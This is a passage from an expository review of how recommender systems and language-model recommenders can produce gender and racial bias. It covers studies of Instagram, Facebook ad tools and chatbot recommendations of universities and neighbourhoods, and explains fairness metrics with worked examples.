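Ana-Andreea Stoica, Christopher Riederer and Augustin Chaintreau of Columbia University tested how suggesting accounts would affect a real network. Starting in 2014, before Instagram began suggesting accounts, they collected data on about 550,000 of its users, 54% of whom were women. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) reports that men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women favoured other women by a factor of 1.1.

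The researchers then worked out which accounts two standard recommenders would have suggested. Adamic-Adar suggests accounts that share many connections with the user, and gives less weight to a shared connection who is very popular. The other takes a two-step random walk, from the user to one of their connections and then to one of that person's connections.

Martineau reports a figure of 48% for women with at least ten connections, and figures of 36% under Adamic-Adar and 30% under the random walk for women whom the recommenders would suggest to at least ten people. These are more likely to be women's share of the accounts above each threshold than percentages of all women, as the article presents them, because its starting figures for men and women, 52% and 48%, add up to 100. On that reading, women were 54% of users, 48% of those with at least ten connections, and about a third of those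 whom a recommender would suggest to at least ten people. At the very top, the figures were 26% and 28%.

Both methods favour people who can be reached by many routes, and each new connection adds routes. A small male advantage among popular accounts can therefore become a large one among suggested accounts. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a detailed summary of the study, adds that men's stronger preference for their own gender persisted after the researchers controlled for how much people posted. The researchers didn't measure photo quality, as a reader objected in the comments, and better photos could explain some of men's original lead. But the further drop in women's share, from 48% to 36% or 30%, comes from the recommenders.

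The study also contains a proof about a model in which a fraction r of newcomers, less than half, belongs to the red group. Newcomers of both colours accept every link to their own colour and reject some links to the other, at the same rate for both groups. Without suggestions, the red group's share of links settles at a value α below r. When suggestions based on two-step random walks supply some of the links, it settles below α. So in this model, suggestions further reduce the share of links of a smaller group that is as homophilic as the larger one. On Instagram, by contrast, women were the larger group, and lost ground because they were less homophilic than men.

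The results show which accounts two textbook methods would have suggested to Instagram's users in 2014. Users never saw these suggestions, and the results don't show what happened after Instagram introduced its own.

### When the loop runs many times

In *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems*, Fabbri, Croci and colleagues (2021) simulated 20 rounds of recommendations to see what happens when people accept some suggestions and the recommender learns from the result. Their 2020 study, which introduced the term "disparate visibility" for the gap between groups, covered only one round and so could not show this.

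The researchers started with 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and 2.8 million links showing who had posted on whose wall. They split the users at age 16, which produced a minority of 30%. They also made four variants of the network, with different group sizes and levels of homophily, by relabelling users and rewiring links. In each round, a random fifth of the users each received three suggestions, all friends of friends. Simulated users accepted or rejected the suggestions, and the recommendation program was retrained on the enlarged network.

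Fabbri and colleagues measure a group's homophily as the share of its links that stay within the group, minus the group's share of the population. This makes it easy to calculate which group receives more than its share of links before any recommendations are made. In one variant, the minority is 10% of users and sends half of its links to its own members, while the majority links without regard to group. If all users are equally active, the minority receives 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 14% of all links. In another variant, the minority is 30% of users but sends only 5% of its links to its own members, and it receives 22.5% of all links.

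The recommenders increased existing advantages. A minority gained exposure under every recommender tested if it was homophilic enough, and lost exposure if its members linked mostly to outsiders. The minority's homophily determined how quickly the gap in exposure grew, and its size determined how large the gap became. How users decided which suggestions to accept mattered much less. After a few rounds, some recommenders sent most new links to a few accounts in each group, at every level of homophily, so a group can gain exposure overall while most of its members gain none.

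A homophilic minority does well in Fabbri and colleagues' study and poorly in Karimi and colleagues', but the two studies make different assumptions about the majority. In three of Fabbri and colleagues' four variants, the majority has no preference, so a homophilic minority gets its proportional share of links from the majority and extra links from its own members. In Karimi and colleagues' main model, the majority is as homophilic as the minority and four times as large. In both studies, a group's prospects depend on the other group's homophily as well as its own.

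*Link recommendations* (2022) applied five recommenders repeatedly to artificial networks and found that the change in the minority's share of the top 10% by PageRank depended on both the algorithm and the initial homophily. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which presents the same experiments, reports that when both groups were homophilic, larger minorities lost visibility under every algorithm except collaborative filtering and node2vec, which learns vectors from random walks on the network. Fabbri and colleagues' statement that a homophilic minority gains from every recommender therefore does not always hold when the majority is also homophilic.

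Other recent simulations extend this work to posts and creators but don't settle the question. *Authenticity and exclusion* (2024) used components modelled on Twitter's published recommender code and found that minority groups' professional posts became less visible. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) studies creators' visibility but leaves out homophily and one-way links, and warns that such features could change its results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Bias Analysis in Graph-Based Personalization Systems*, Ahire, Correia and colleagues tested vectors trained to hide a sensitive attribute and found that bias could still affect them once a simulated recommender used them.

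### What researchers have seen on platforms

Observations of real platforms show unequal visibility more clearly than its cause. *Who Belongs Together?* (2026), a study of the lists of suggested accounts that users of the social network Bluesky compile for each other, summarises a 2016 analysis of Twitter which found that users perceived as female were at a disadvantage among the most visible accounts. This matches the models' prediction that gaps are widest among the most visible accounts, but it would also be expected if Twitter's users preferred to follow men and the recommender had no effect. Separating these explanations would take an experiment in which a platform withholds suggestions from some users at random.

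Outsiders can test a recommender by creating accounts that behave differently and recording what each is shown. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, ran 160 automated YouTube accounts. Half mostly watched videos about cars, sport and gaming, and the other half mostly watched how-to, style and personal videos. Both groups spent a fifth of their views on news and politics. Over 150 steps, the two groups' recommendations came to differ in the political issues, ideological leanings and politicians they contained. A simple model that recommends what similar users watched reproduced the difference.

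The experiment shows that non-political viewing habits affect which political content YouTube recommends. It can't show that gender is the reason, because the accounts had no gender apart from their viewing, and they kept choosing different categories throughout the test. A woman who watches gaming videos would presumably be recommended the "male" political content. As with A and B, whether that is stereotyping depends on whether people who watch gaming videos want that content for reasons unrelated to their gender.

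### Audiences that resemble a list

Advertising provides more direct evidence from a working platform, because advertisers receive reports on who saw their adverts. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool takes a list of people from an advertiser and finds other users who resemble them. With vectors like SocialVec's, a program could do this by averaging the vectors of the people on the list and choosing the users nearest to the average. Facebook has not published its method, but for any tool of this kind, if the people on the list are mostly men, the traits they share will include those that men tend to share.

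In 2019 Facebook settled a lawsuit over housing discrimination by agreeing to change its tool for finding users similar to those on an advertiser's list, for adverts about housing, credit and jobs. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, could not use age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or postcode. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) compared the two versions by giving both the same lists of 10,000 people from public voter records and asking for the most similar 1% of American users.

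When given a list of only women, the old tool delivered a neutral advert for Google's search engine to an audience that was 96.1% female. The new tool, which had no access to gender, delivered it to an audience that was 91.2% female. When the list contained only men, the old tool's audience was more than 99% male and the new tool's was more than 95% male. When everyone on the list came from a single age group, the audiences were also close to that age.

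Facebook doesn't report race or party, so the researchers used its estimates of how many people an advert could reach. In the paper's example, a large group of white voters has a reach of 81,000. Excluding these voters from a lookalike audience cuts its reach from 397,000 to 360,000. The missing 37,000 people are about 46% of the group, so that is the share of those voters whom the tool had selected. The researchers repeated this for other groups and both tools:

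| People on the list | Group measured | Share selected, old tool | Share selected, new tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Black voters | 61.0% | 62.3% |
| Black voters | White voters | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Black voters | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| White voters | White voters | 42.0% | 35.8% |
| Democrats | Democrats | 51.6% | 42.2% |
| Democrats | Republicans | 31.8% | 25.8% |
| Republicans | Democrats | 28.1% | 25.0% |
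| Republicans | Republicans | 50.0% | 47.0% |

Given a list of Black voters, the old tool was about 3.8 times as likely to select a Black voter as a white one, and the new tool was about 5.1 times as likely. In 20 repetitions with other lists, the racial skew was slightly smaller with the new tool than with the old one. In both tests, removing the protected fields made little difference. For Democrats, the ratio was 1.6 with both tools. These figures cover only the North Carolina voters whom the researchers could identify, a minority of the people in the audiences.

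Sapiezynski and colleagues also imitated an employer who wants more people like its current staff. They matched about 11,000 Facebook employees through company email addresses and used them as the list for a job advert. The resulting audience was 88% male, and men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of it. For a list of random Americans, the figures were 54% and 15%. An employer could easily have used the new tool this way in good faith, believing that Facebook had removed the risk of discrimination.

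### From the audience to the advert

After an advertiser chooses an audience, the platform decides who in that audience sees each advert. Sapiezynski and colleagues used the same audience, based on random Americans, for two job adverts. The people who saw the advert for supermarket jobs were 72% female, while those who saw the advert for jobs in artificial intelligence were 66% male. The researchers attribute the difference to Facebook's estimates of which adverts are relevant to whom. Even a perfectly balanced audience would therefore not have been enough to give women and men the same chance of seeing each advert.

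In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a case with the US Department of Justice. It agreed to withdraw Special Ad Audiences and to build a system that brings the mix of sexes and estimated races among people who see a housing advert closer to the mix among people eligible to see it. This shifts the focus of regulation from the data the system uses to the audience an advert reaches.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Facebook's delivery of job adverts discriminated by gender, and France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion later that year. Both cases began with tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which had placed job adverts without asking Facebook to target men or women. The two equality bodies held the platform responsible for the skew in who saw the adverts, though their decisions do not bind Meta as a court judgment would.

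## How bias is measured in a list of recommendations

Testers could find the skew in Facebook's job adverts by comparing how many men and women saw them. Personal lists of films, songs or posts are harder to judge, because their recipients may want different things.

Suppose a film service has 100 female and 100 male users. Of the women, 70 like only romance films and 30 like only action films, and for the men these numbers are reversed. A gender-based program sends ten romance films to every woman and ten action films to every man. A history-based program sends each user ten films of the kind they have watched before, and a uniform program sends everyone five of each.

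| | Gender-based | History-based | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance share of women's lists minus that of men's | 100 points | 40 points | 0 points |
| Recommended films that women like | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| Recommended films that men like | 70% | 100% | 50% |
| Films that stay on the list if only the user's stated gender changes | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

All three programs work equally well for women and men, so checking only for that would miss the problem with the gender-based program, which gets 60 of the 200 users completely wrong. Checking only whether women and men receive different films would flag the history-based program, but its 40-point gap comes entirely from what the users like, so a difference between groups is not enough to show stereotyping.

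The test in the last row singles out the gender-based program, but only when the program reads the user's stated gender. If the program instead infers gender from a proxy, such as the user's follows, it passes the test and still makes stereotyped recommendations.

### Changing one word in a request

The test in the last row is the basis of FaiRLLM, a benchmark for language models that Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* They asked ChatGPT for 20 songs or films as "a fan" of a singer or director, then repeated the request with a word added, as in "a female fan". They did this for 500 singers and 500 directors, with words for eight attributes, including race, religion and country.

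For each added word, they compared the new list R_a with the neutral list R. The simplest of their comparisons is Jaccard similarity, the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(R, R_a) = |R ∩ R_a| / |R ∪ R_a|

Averaging this over all the singers or directors gives a similarity S(a) for each value a of the attribute. Two summaries then measure how unequal the values are. The range, which Zhang and colleagues call SNSR, is the highest similarity minus the lowest, and the spread, SNSV, is the standard deviation:

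SNSR = max S(a) − min S(a)

SNSV = √[ (1/n) Σ_a (S(a) − S̄)² ]

Here n is the number of values and S̄ is their average similarity. Suppose each list has ten films. The list for a female fan shares 7 films with the neutral list, so the two lists contain 13 different films and the similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. The list for a male fan shares 9, so its similarity is 9/11, or 0.82. The range is 0.28 and the spread is 0.14.

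The method needs only the model's answers, so outsiders can apply it to any chatbot. But it compares each group's list only with the neutral list, and two lists can be equally similar to the neutral list while differing from each other. For example, if the neutral list contains films 1 to 10, women get films 1 to 5 plus five new romances, and men get films 6 to 10 plus five new action films, both similarities are 5/15 and the range is 0. This is a perfect score, even though the women's and men's lists have no films in common. Comparing the two groups' lists directly would reveal the difference.

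The neutral list is also a questionable standard. Zhang and colleagues treat the group whose recommendations are least similar to the neutral list as disadvantaged, but that list is what the model recommends when it is given less information about the user, and it may suit one group better than others. Kantharuban and colleagues found that chatbots' default suggestions of universities and neighbourhoods were close to those for white users. A list that differs from such a default may be better for the person who receives it.

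Some of the change has nothing to do with the attribute. In the music test, even the added words with the least effect changed about two of the 20 songs on average. A useful control would be a word that nobody associates with musical taste, such as "left-handed". The range also tends to be larger by chance when an attribute has more values. If four similarities differ only by random noise, their expected range is about 1.8 times that of two, so a larger range for country than for gender could partly reflect the number of countries.

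Jaccard similarity doesn't depend on the order of the items, so Zhang and colleagues also use PRAG*, which is roughly the share of pairs of items that appear in the same order on both lists. If the model reverses a list, Jaccard similarity stays at 1 and PRAG* falls to 0. Which measure is better depends on whether people read the whole list or only the top.

### Word overlap, meaning and phrasing

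These comparisons count two items as the same only if their names match. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, the film lists became much less similar because ChatGPT mixed Chinese and English titles. The problem is worse for news headlines and job titles, which a language model may invent. "Shares fall after rate rise" and "Stocks drop as rates go up" count as different items, although they mean nearly the same thing.

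Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026), in *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, therefore added a comparison based on meaning. They gave three language models ten items from a person's reading or job history and asked for five recommendations. In some prompts, they replaced "this user" with a pronoun or a role such as "a senior citizen". They then compared the lists with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are by comparing the vectors a language model assigns to their words. They compared the items position by position, so a list whose items had all moved down one place would still get a low score.

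Comparing recommendations by their exact words or by their meaning can lead to different conclusions. Rotar and colleagues tested two instructions asking Llama 3.1 to be fair in job recommendations with roles that suggest age. A general instruction did better on exact overlap, with a range of 0.139 against 0.191 for one that named the attribute. The instruction that named the attribute did better on similarity of meaning, with a range of 0.140 against 0.195.

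The range can also be small when mentioning a role replaces the whole list. For news, the scores for the age-related roles were often close to 0 because every role produced a list with almost nothing in common with the neutral one. If all the similarities are 0, the range is 0 as well. The range should therefore always be reported with the similarities used to calculate it.

The phrasing of the rest of the request also affects the measured bias. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 for gender bias using three phrasings of the same film request. The phrasing changed the size of the measured bias but did not remove the gap between the bias in the model's internal states and the bias in its output. Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller change by misspelling the attribute. Requests from an "Afrian" or "Africcan" fan still produced lists further from the neutral one than misspellings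 of "American" did, which makes it less likely that the difference depended on one exact word. A careful test would use many phrasings and report how much the result varies across them.

### Who is on the list

Another approach looks at what the lists contain. Kantharuban and colleagues asked chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods, and looked up the share of people of the user's race in each place. For a list R and a group g, they calculated

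mean share(R, g) = (1/|R|) Σ_{r ∈ R} (people of group g in r) / (all people in r)

The advantage over list overlap is that the average shows whether Black users are recommended places with more Black residents. But very different lists can have the same average. Three universities where 30% of students are Black have a mean share of 30%, and so do two where 5% are Black plus a historically Black university where 80% are.

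Kantharuban and colleagues used two further measures for neighbourhoods. Normalised entropy measures how evenly the recommendations are spread over the n possible places, from 0 if they all go to one place to 1 if every place gets the same number. With p_i as the share that goes to place i,

H = − Σ_i p_i log p_i / log n

Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the recommendations P are from a real distribution Q, such as where people of the user's race live. In its standard form it compares both with their average, M:

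JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ_i p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ_i q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no place in common. Take a city with four neighbourhoods, which are home to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its Black residents. A chatbot could distribute its recommendations to Black users in these ways:

| Share of recommendations for each neighbourhood | Entropy | Divergence from reality |
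|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1 | 0.04 |
| 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.92 | 0.15 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.92 | 0 |

Entropy can't distinguish the last two rows, although one is the reverse of the other. Divergence can, but its ideal score, 0, means only that the recommendations match present conditions, which may themselves result from discrimination. Kantharuban and colleagues mention redlining, the practice of denying minority groups housing and services outside certain areas of American cities. A chatbot with a divergence of 0 would direct Black users to the areas where such practices concentrated Black residents.

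For posts, the question is usually whose work gets recommended. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, had language models choose 10 posts from each of 100 pools of 100. They measured directional skew, which is a group's share of the recommended posts minus its share of the posts passed over:

skew(g) = share of g among recommended − share of g among passed over

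If women wrote 45 of the 100 posts in a pool and 3 of the 10 that the model chose, the skew is 30% − 42/90, or about −17 points. In a single list, that is weak evidence of bias, because random selection would produce a skew at least that large, in either direction, about half the time. Averaged over 100 pools, the typical random error drops to under two points. Small groups remain a problem, because the model may repeatedly choose the same author for their style. Pagan and colleagues advise particular caution about their Asian group, which had only 17 members.

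Skew doesn't take account of position. Suppose half the posts in a pool are by women, and a model recommends five by men followed by five by women. The skew is 0, but readers are more likely to see the posts at the top. Exposure measures allow for this by giving each position a weight. With a common choice of weights, the exposure of post i is

exposure(i) = Σ_u 1 / log₂(1 + rank of i in the list for user u)

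First place counts as 1, third as 0.5 and seventh as 0.33. The five women therefore receive 35% of the exposure on that list, although they wrote half of the posts. Some measures instead compare each item's exposure with its relevance to users, usually judged by past clicks and likes. These measures allow more relevant posts to get more exposure.

### The labels behind the percentages

Measuring group shares requires deciding who belongs to which group. If a program guesses authors' gender and mislabels a random fraction e of them, the measured skew is the true skew multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a skew of 10 points is measured as 8.

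Errors in labelling authors' gender can produce a measured skew where none exists if the errors aren't random. Suppose women wrote half of 100 posts, including 10 of the 20 about football. A model recommends ten football posts, five of them by women, so the true skew is 0. If a program labels every football post as written by a man and all other posts correctly, it labels none of the recommended posts as women's, but 40 of the 90 others. The measured skew against women is then 44 percentage points. Pagan and colleagues avoided this problem by using posts from 1,000 people who had stated their own characteristics in a survey.

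The choice of categories matters as much as the labels. Pagan and colleagues found that left-leaning and right-leaning authors were both over-represented, while those in and near the centre were under-represented. A comparison of only left and right would have missed most of that pattern. Many tests also include only two genders or leave out people of mixed ethnicity, so they can't show how a system treats people outside their categories.

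Checking each category separately can also miss bias that affects combinations of categories. If 80% of the recommendations that young women and older men receive suit them, but only 40% do for older women and young men, and the four groups are the same size, then the average is 60% for women, men, young people and older people, so separate checks of gender and age would find no difference.

### How well the list suits the person

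Measures of equal accuracy compare how good the recommendations are for different groups. The tester scores each user's list against items the user is known to like, then compares the groups' average scores. Ma and colleagues describe a version for language models that checks whether changing a stated attribute makes the list less useful to the user, not just different. This is closer to measuring harm than list overlap is, but it depends on knowing what users want.

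Records of clicks and follows are an imperfect guide to users' preferences, because they partly reflect earlier recommendations. A new program can therefore be scored as accurate for repeating old suggestions that users acted on.

Group averages also conceal how much individuals differ. The Gini coefficient, used earlier for inequality among popular accounts, can measure inequality in the quality of recommendations too. For n people or groups with scores x and average x̄, it is

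G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2 n² x̄)

A recommender system can look fair when groups are compared while serving many people in each group badly. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025) gives an example with one group of 11 users and another of 901. Their average scores for recommendation quality were 0.546 and 0.471. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, was only 0.037 between the groups but 0.446 among the 912 individuals. Rampisela picked these groups by hand, but found the same tendency in tests of eight recommenders on three datasets.

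Calibration compares a list with the user's own history. Ahn and Lin (2023), in *Break Out of a Pigeonhole*, measure miscalibration by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the share p(c) of each film genre c in what a user has watched and its share q(c) in what the system recommends:

MC = Σ_c p(c) log [ p(c) / q(c) ]

Suppose 70% of the films a user has watched are action and 30% are romance. With natural logarithms, a list of nine action films and one romance scores 0.15, and an even split scores 0.08. A list without any romance scores infinity, so programs usually blend in a little of the user's history to keep the score finite. Calibration compares the list with the user's own history rather than a group's, so it is closer to the definition of stereotyping than the earlier measures are. However, it can't account for people who would like to try something new.

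Ahn and Lin also propose a direct measure of stereotyping. They calculate how far each user's tastes are from the average user's, and how far each user's recommendations are from the average recommendations:

ST = 1 − (average distance between recommendations) / (average distance between tastes)

Here, each distance is measured from one user to the average. If the typical distance is 0.4 for tastes and 0.1 for recommendations, ST is 0.75, meaning that the system has removed three quarters of the variation between people. An ST of 0 means that recommendations vary as much as tastes do, but they can still be wrong. For example, a system that recommended action films to romance fans and romance films to action fans could score 0.

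Tests on a standard set of film ratings show that calibration and ST can give conflicting results on real lists. Of the five recommenders that Ahn and Lin compared, a simple one that suggests what similar users liked had the lowest miscalibration and the highest stereotyping score. It matched users' genres best on average, but its lists varied least from one person to another. Users with unusual tastes tended to get the most stereotyped recommendations under Ahn and Lin's measure for individuals.

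The formula measures how far recommendations are pulled towards the average of all users. Replacing that average with the average for each gender would test more directly whether a program treats a woman as a typical woman. In the film service at the start of this section, the gender-based program would then score 1, because all women get one kind of list and all men get another. The history-based program would score 0.

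### Association tests on vectors

A tester with access to the vectors can also check them for bias before a program produces any list. The best-known method is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published in 2017. It checks, for example, whether the vectors for men's names are closer to those for career words and the vectors for women's names are closer to those for family words. The result describes the set of vectors as a whole.

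Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, adapted the idea to give each user a separate score. They put a made-up word unique to the user at the start of each of that user's posts, then trained the language model BERT a little further, so that the vector for the made-up word came to summarise how the user writes. For a user vector u and two lists of words or phrases, A and B, the score is

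s(u) = [ mean cos(u, a) − mean cos(u, b) ] / sd

where a and b run through the two lists and sd is the standard deviation of all the similarities together. Suppose the similarities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 for the words in A, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 for those in B. The means differ by 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.17 and the score is about 1.8, so the user is closer to A.

A permutation test estimates whether chance could explain such a score. The program pools the words, splits them randomly into two new lists, recalculates the score, and repeats this 2,000 times. The p-value is essentially the share of these random splits that produce a score at least as far from 0 as the original. Because the researchers test many users, they also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the results called significant.

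In the example, there are 20 ways to divide six words between two lists of three, and two of them are as extreme as the actual division. The p-value is therefore about 0.1, and no user could get a lower one with lists this short. The test shuffles words, not posts, so it also doesn't show whether a user has written enough for the vector to be reliable.

Bento and colleagues' results from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum, show why a comparison group matters. They had on average about five sentences for each of 2,082 users. For each of the seven pairs of word lists, the test found a significant association for either practically every user, as with racial slurs against neutral terms, or practically nobody. The users may all write that way, but the pattern could also arise if training places all user vectors in the same region, nearer to one list than the other. Scores for ordinary users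 from outside the forum would help show which explanation is right. In another of their tests, which had a comparison group, the best single score separated automated Twitter accounts from human ones with an AUC of 0.96.

POLAR's vectors are built from what people write, while SocialVec's are built from whom they follow. Since SocialVec has vectors for accounts rather than words, the test would need two lists of accounts instead. Lotan and Minkov's political score for news outlets nearly fits this design, but its lists contain only one account each, Trump's and Obama's, which makes a permutation test useless.

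The choice of lists determines what the score means, whichever vectors are used. Bento and colleagues warn that researchers may build their own biases into the word lists. They also cite earlier findings that association scores can be unstable and only loosely related to harm.

### Stereotypes inside the items

None of the measures above would detect stereotypes in the recommended items themselves. A system could recommend a film full of stereotypes to everybody, with equal accuracy for every group. *Mirror, Mirror* (Ungruh, Al Nahadi and Pera, 2025) examined the top ten films and books suggested by a wide range of recommenders for stereotypes of gender, race and religion, because children who see such items may absorb the stereotypes. Every recommender often suggested stereotypical items, and no type of recommender was consistently worse than the others. Gender stereotypes were the most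 common and appeared in almost every list.

That last figure needs a comparison with the catalogue. If a quarter of all films contain a gender stereotype, a list of ten films chosen at random has a 94% chance of including at least one of them, since 1 − 0.75¹⁰ = 0.94. Whether the recommender or the film industry is responsible makes no difference to a child who sees the list, but it matters to someone trying to fix the recommender. For that purpose, the more useful number is the share of stereotypical items on the lists minus their share in the catalogue.

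### Scores that cannot mean what they seem to

Many fairness measures run from 0 to 1. Rampisela examined more than 29 of them, mostly measures of fairness to individual items or users, and found that some can't reach the ends of their scale. Suppose a service has 4,000 films and shows ten to each of 100 users. Even if it never shows the same film twice, it can show only 1,000 films, so the other 3,000 get no exposure. The Gini coefficient for exposure, where 0 means equal exposure, is then 0.75, which looks very unfair but is the best possible result. Rampisela rescales such measures so that the fairest and least fair possible lists score 0 and 1.

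Other measures are undefined in some situations, such as when they require division by zero, and one measure can give a perfect score whatever the lists contain. Some use only a tiny part of their scale. Rampisela cites a case in which two measures, both with 0 as the fairest score, were applied to the same systems. One gave scores between 0 and 0.04 and the other between 0.6 and 1, so the systems looked almost perfectly fair by the first measure and quite unfair by the second.

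Published formulas can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues report scores of about 0.25 for a third comparison, SERP*, which gives more weight to items near the top. Their formula can't produce such low scores for the music lists, because two lists of 20 that share 18 songs must score at least 0.81. Ahn and Lin use the formula 1 − q/p to measure whether a system amplifies a preference, and say that positive values mean amplification. But if a genre makes up 20% of what users watch (p) and 30% of what the system recommends (q), the result is −0.5, even though the system has amplified the preference.

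Rampisela concludes that some measures are better suited to comparing systems than to judging one system alone. Even comparisons can depend on the measure, since some measures rank the same recommenders differently.

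## How language models adjust recommendations to who the user seems to be

A chatbot can recommend films or neighbourhoods after reading a sentence or two from a user, who can't see whether it has inferred their gender, class or ethnicity. No single study traces the whole process, in which a cue leads the model to infer a trait and then change its recommendation, so the evidence has to come from studies that each cover part of it. This section starts with follow lists because researchers have given the same lists to a language model and to SocialVec.

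### A follow list as a prompt

Lotan and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the candidates they had already ranked with SocialVec's vectors in 14 categories. They first asked it to rank them for Twitter users in general, then for a particular user, naming 12, 25 or 50 accounts that the user followed. The table compares GPT-4o's mean average precision with that of the vectors when both had similar information.

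| Accounts known | GPT-4o | Vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.468 (popularity ranking) |
| 12 for GPT-4o, 10 for the vectors, from the other 13 categories | 0.553 | 0.517 |
| 25 for GPT-4o, 20 for the vectors, from the other 13 categories | 0.560 | 0.521 |
| 50 for both, from the user's full follow list | 0.600 | 0.562 |

GPT-4o scores higher than the vectors in every row, but it also starts higher, perhaps because it has learned more about what is popular than follower counts show. From those starting points, 50 accounts improve GPT-4o's ranking by 22% and the vectors' by 20%. A model trained mostly on text can therefore make about as much use of a follow list as vectors built from more than a billion follow links.

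The last row changes both the number of accounts and where they come from. Going from 12 accounts to 25 added only 0.007, so most of the jump to 0.600 probably comes from the fuller profiles. GPT-4o's score for sports teams was 0.393 with 12 accounts, 0.391 with 25 and 0.571 with 50. A random sample from someone's full list can include players and sports reporters, who are much better clues to a favourite team than singers are. For car makers, the score fell from 0.487 to 0.409.

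The experiment measured accuracy, so it can't show whether GPT-4o stereotypes. For the user who follows Adam Schefter and Chick-fil-A, the model might pick a country singer because its training text mentions all three in similar contexts, or because it assumes the user is a conservative man. A tester could try to separate these explanations by adding the user's gender to the prompt. If adding "the user is a man" didn't change the recommendations but adding "the user is a woman" changed them a lot, GPT-4o had probably already been assuming the user was a man.

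Language models do guess a person's gender, age, class and politics when asked. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models with web access only the X handles of 1,384 people who had described themselves in a survey. GPT-4o was right more than half the time on all four traits, and OpenAI's o3 on all but politics. The result on class is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had merged three of the five survey answers into "middle class", so a program that always gave that answer might have done as well.

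Alizadeh and colleagues also created 48 fake accounts to find out which parts of a profile help the two GPT models guess a user's traits. Half of the accounts followed 25 news outlets, commentators, athletes, musicians and influencers. The models guessed gender and age more accurately for these accounts, but X suspended 21 of the 48, and the differences among the remaining 27 were not statistically significant. The models also gave answers for the suspended accounts, although only a name and a picture were still visible.

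### Universities and neighbourhoods

Kantharuban and colleagues studied how cues about race change the universities and neighbourhoods that language models recommend. They sent about 120,000 requests to seven models from 2024: two versions each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In half of the requests, a school leaver with certain grades and test scores asked for five universities. In the other half, a recent graduate with a certain budget asked for five neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago.

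Some requests stated the user's race outright, with a sentence such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". Others mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as a sport, a club or a hobby, and others used the grammar of a dialect, as in "I be in school". For each list, the researchers calculated the average share of residents or students who were of the user's race. These are GPT-4o's results for neighbourhoods:

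| Cue in the request | Black users | Hispanic users | Asian users | White users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 35.2% | 10.6% | 39.2% |
| Dialect | 12.5% | 35.7% | 10.4% | 38.1% |
| Associated sport, hobby and so on | 19.7% | 41.6% | 14.3% | 41.0% |
| Stated race | 34.1% | 47.1% | 15.2% | 39.2% |

Stating a race has the largest effect for Black and Hispanic users. They may want this, since people who ask a chatbot to keep their race in mind presumably expect it to affect the recommendations. The results in the third row are more troubling because those users never mentioned race. With Gemini, the associated cues alone raised the Black share from 11.3% to 30.8%, more than halfway to the 44.6% for users who said they were Black.

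The researchers' choice of cues probably makes this effect larger than it would be in ordinary conversations. They asked each model which things were "most uniquely and stereotypically associated" with each group, then removed any that appeared for more than one group, so the requests closely matched the models' stereotypes. Some of the neighbourhood effect may also be reasonable, because a request could name an amenity the user wanted nearby. It makes sense to mention Koreatown to someone who asks to live near a Korean supermarket. University recommendations are a better test, since a preference for a certain sport has less to do with who else is enrolled. For universities, the associated cues raised GPT-4o's figure for Black users from 9.4% to 14.0%.

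Dialect hardly changed which places the models recommended, but it may have changed the reasons they gave. Kantharuban and colleagues ranked the words in the explanations by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure that also linked Chick-fil-A to Republicans. When requests differed only in dialect, the explanations for Black users emphasized part-time work opportunities more, and those for Hispanic users emphasized lenient admissions more.

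These word lists should be read cautiously because PMI can give rare words high scores. The top 20 for dialect also include "greek", "even" and "enough", which fit no obvious stereotype. When Black users stated their race, the explanations mentioned agricultural programmes unusually often. The researchers treat this as a stereotype, but several historically Black universities have "Agricultural" in their names, so the word may appear only because the model recommended one of them.

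### Narrow lists and a White default

When users stated their race, the models kept recommending the same few neighbourhoods. On the entropy scale, where 1 means an even spread over every neighbourhood, the distribution of Black residents scores 0.77, while the models' recommendations to Black users scored between 0.11 and 0.53. The smaller Llama model scored lowest, and the neighbourhoods it suggested contain only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents.

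These entropy figures cover only requests that stated a race, so stating one may not be what narrowed the lists. Kantharuban and colleagues also set the models to always give their most probable answer, which reduces variety, and a recent graduate on a budget wouldn't consider every neighbourhood. Still, if thousands of newcomers ask the same chatbot, a narrow list could steer many of them to the same few places.

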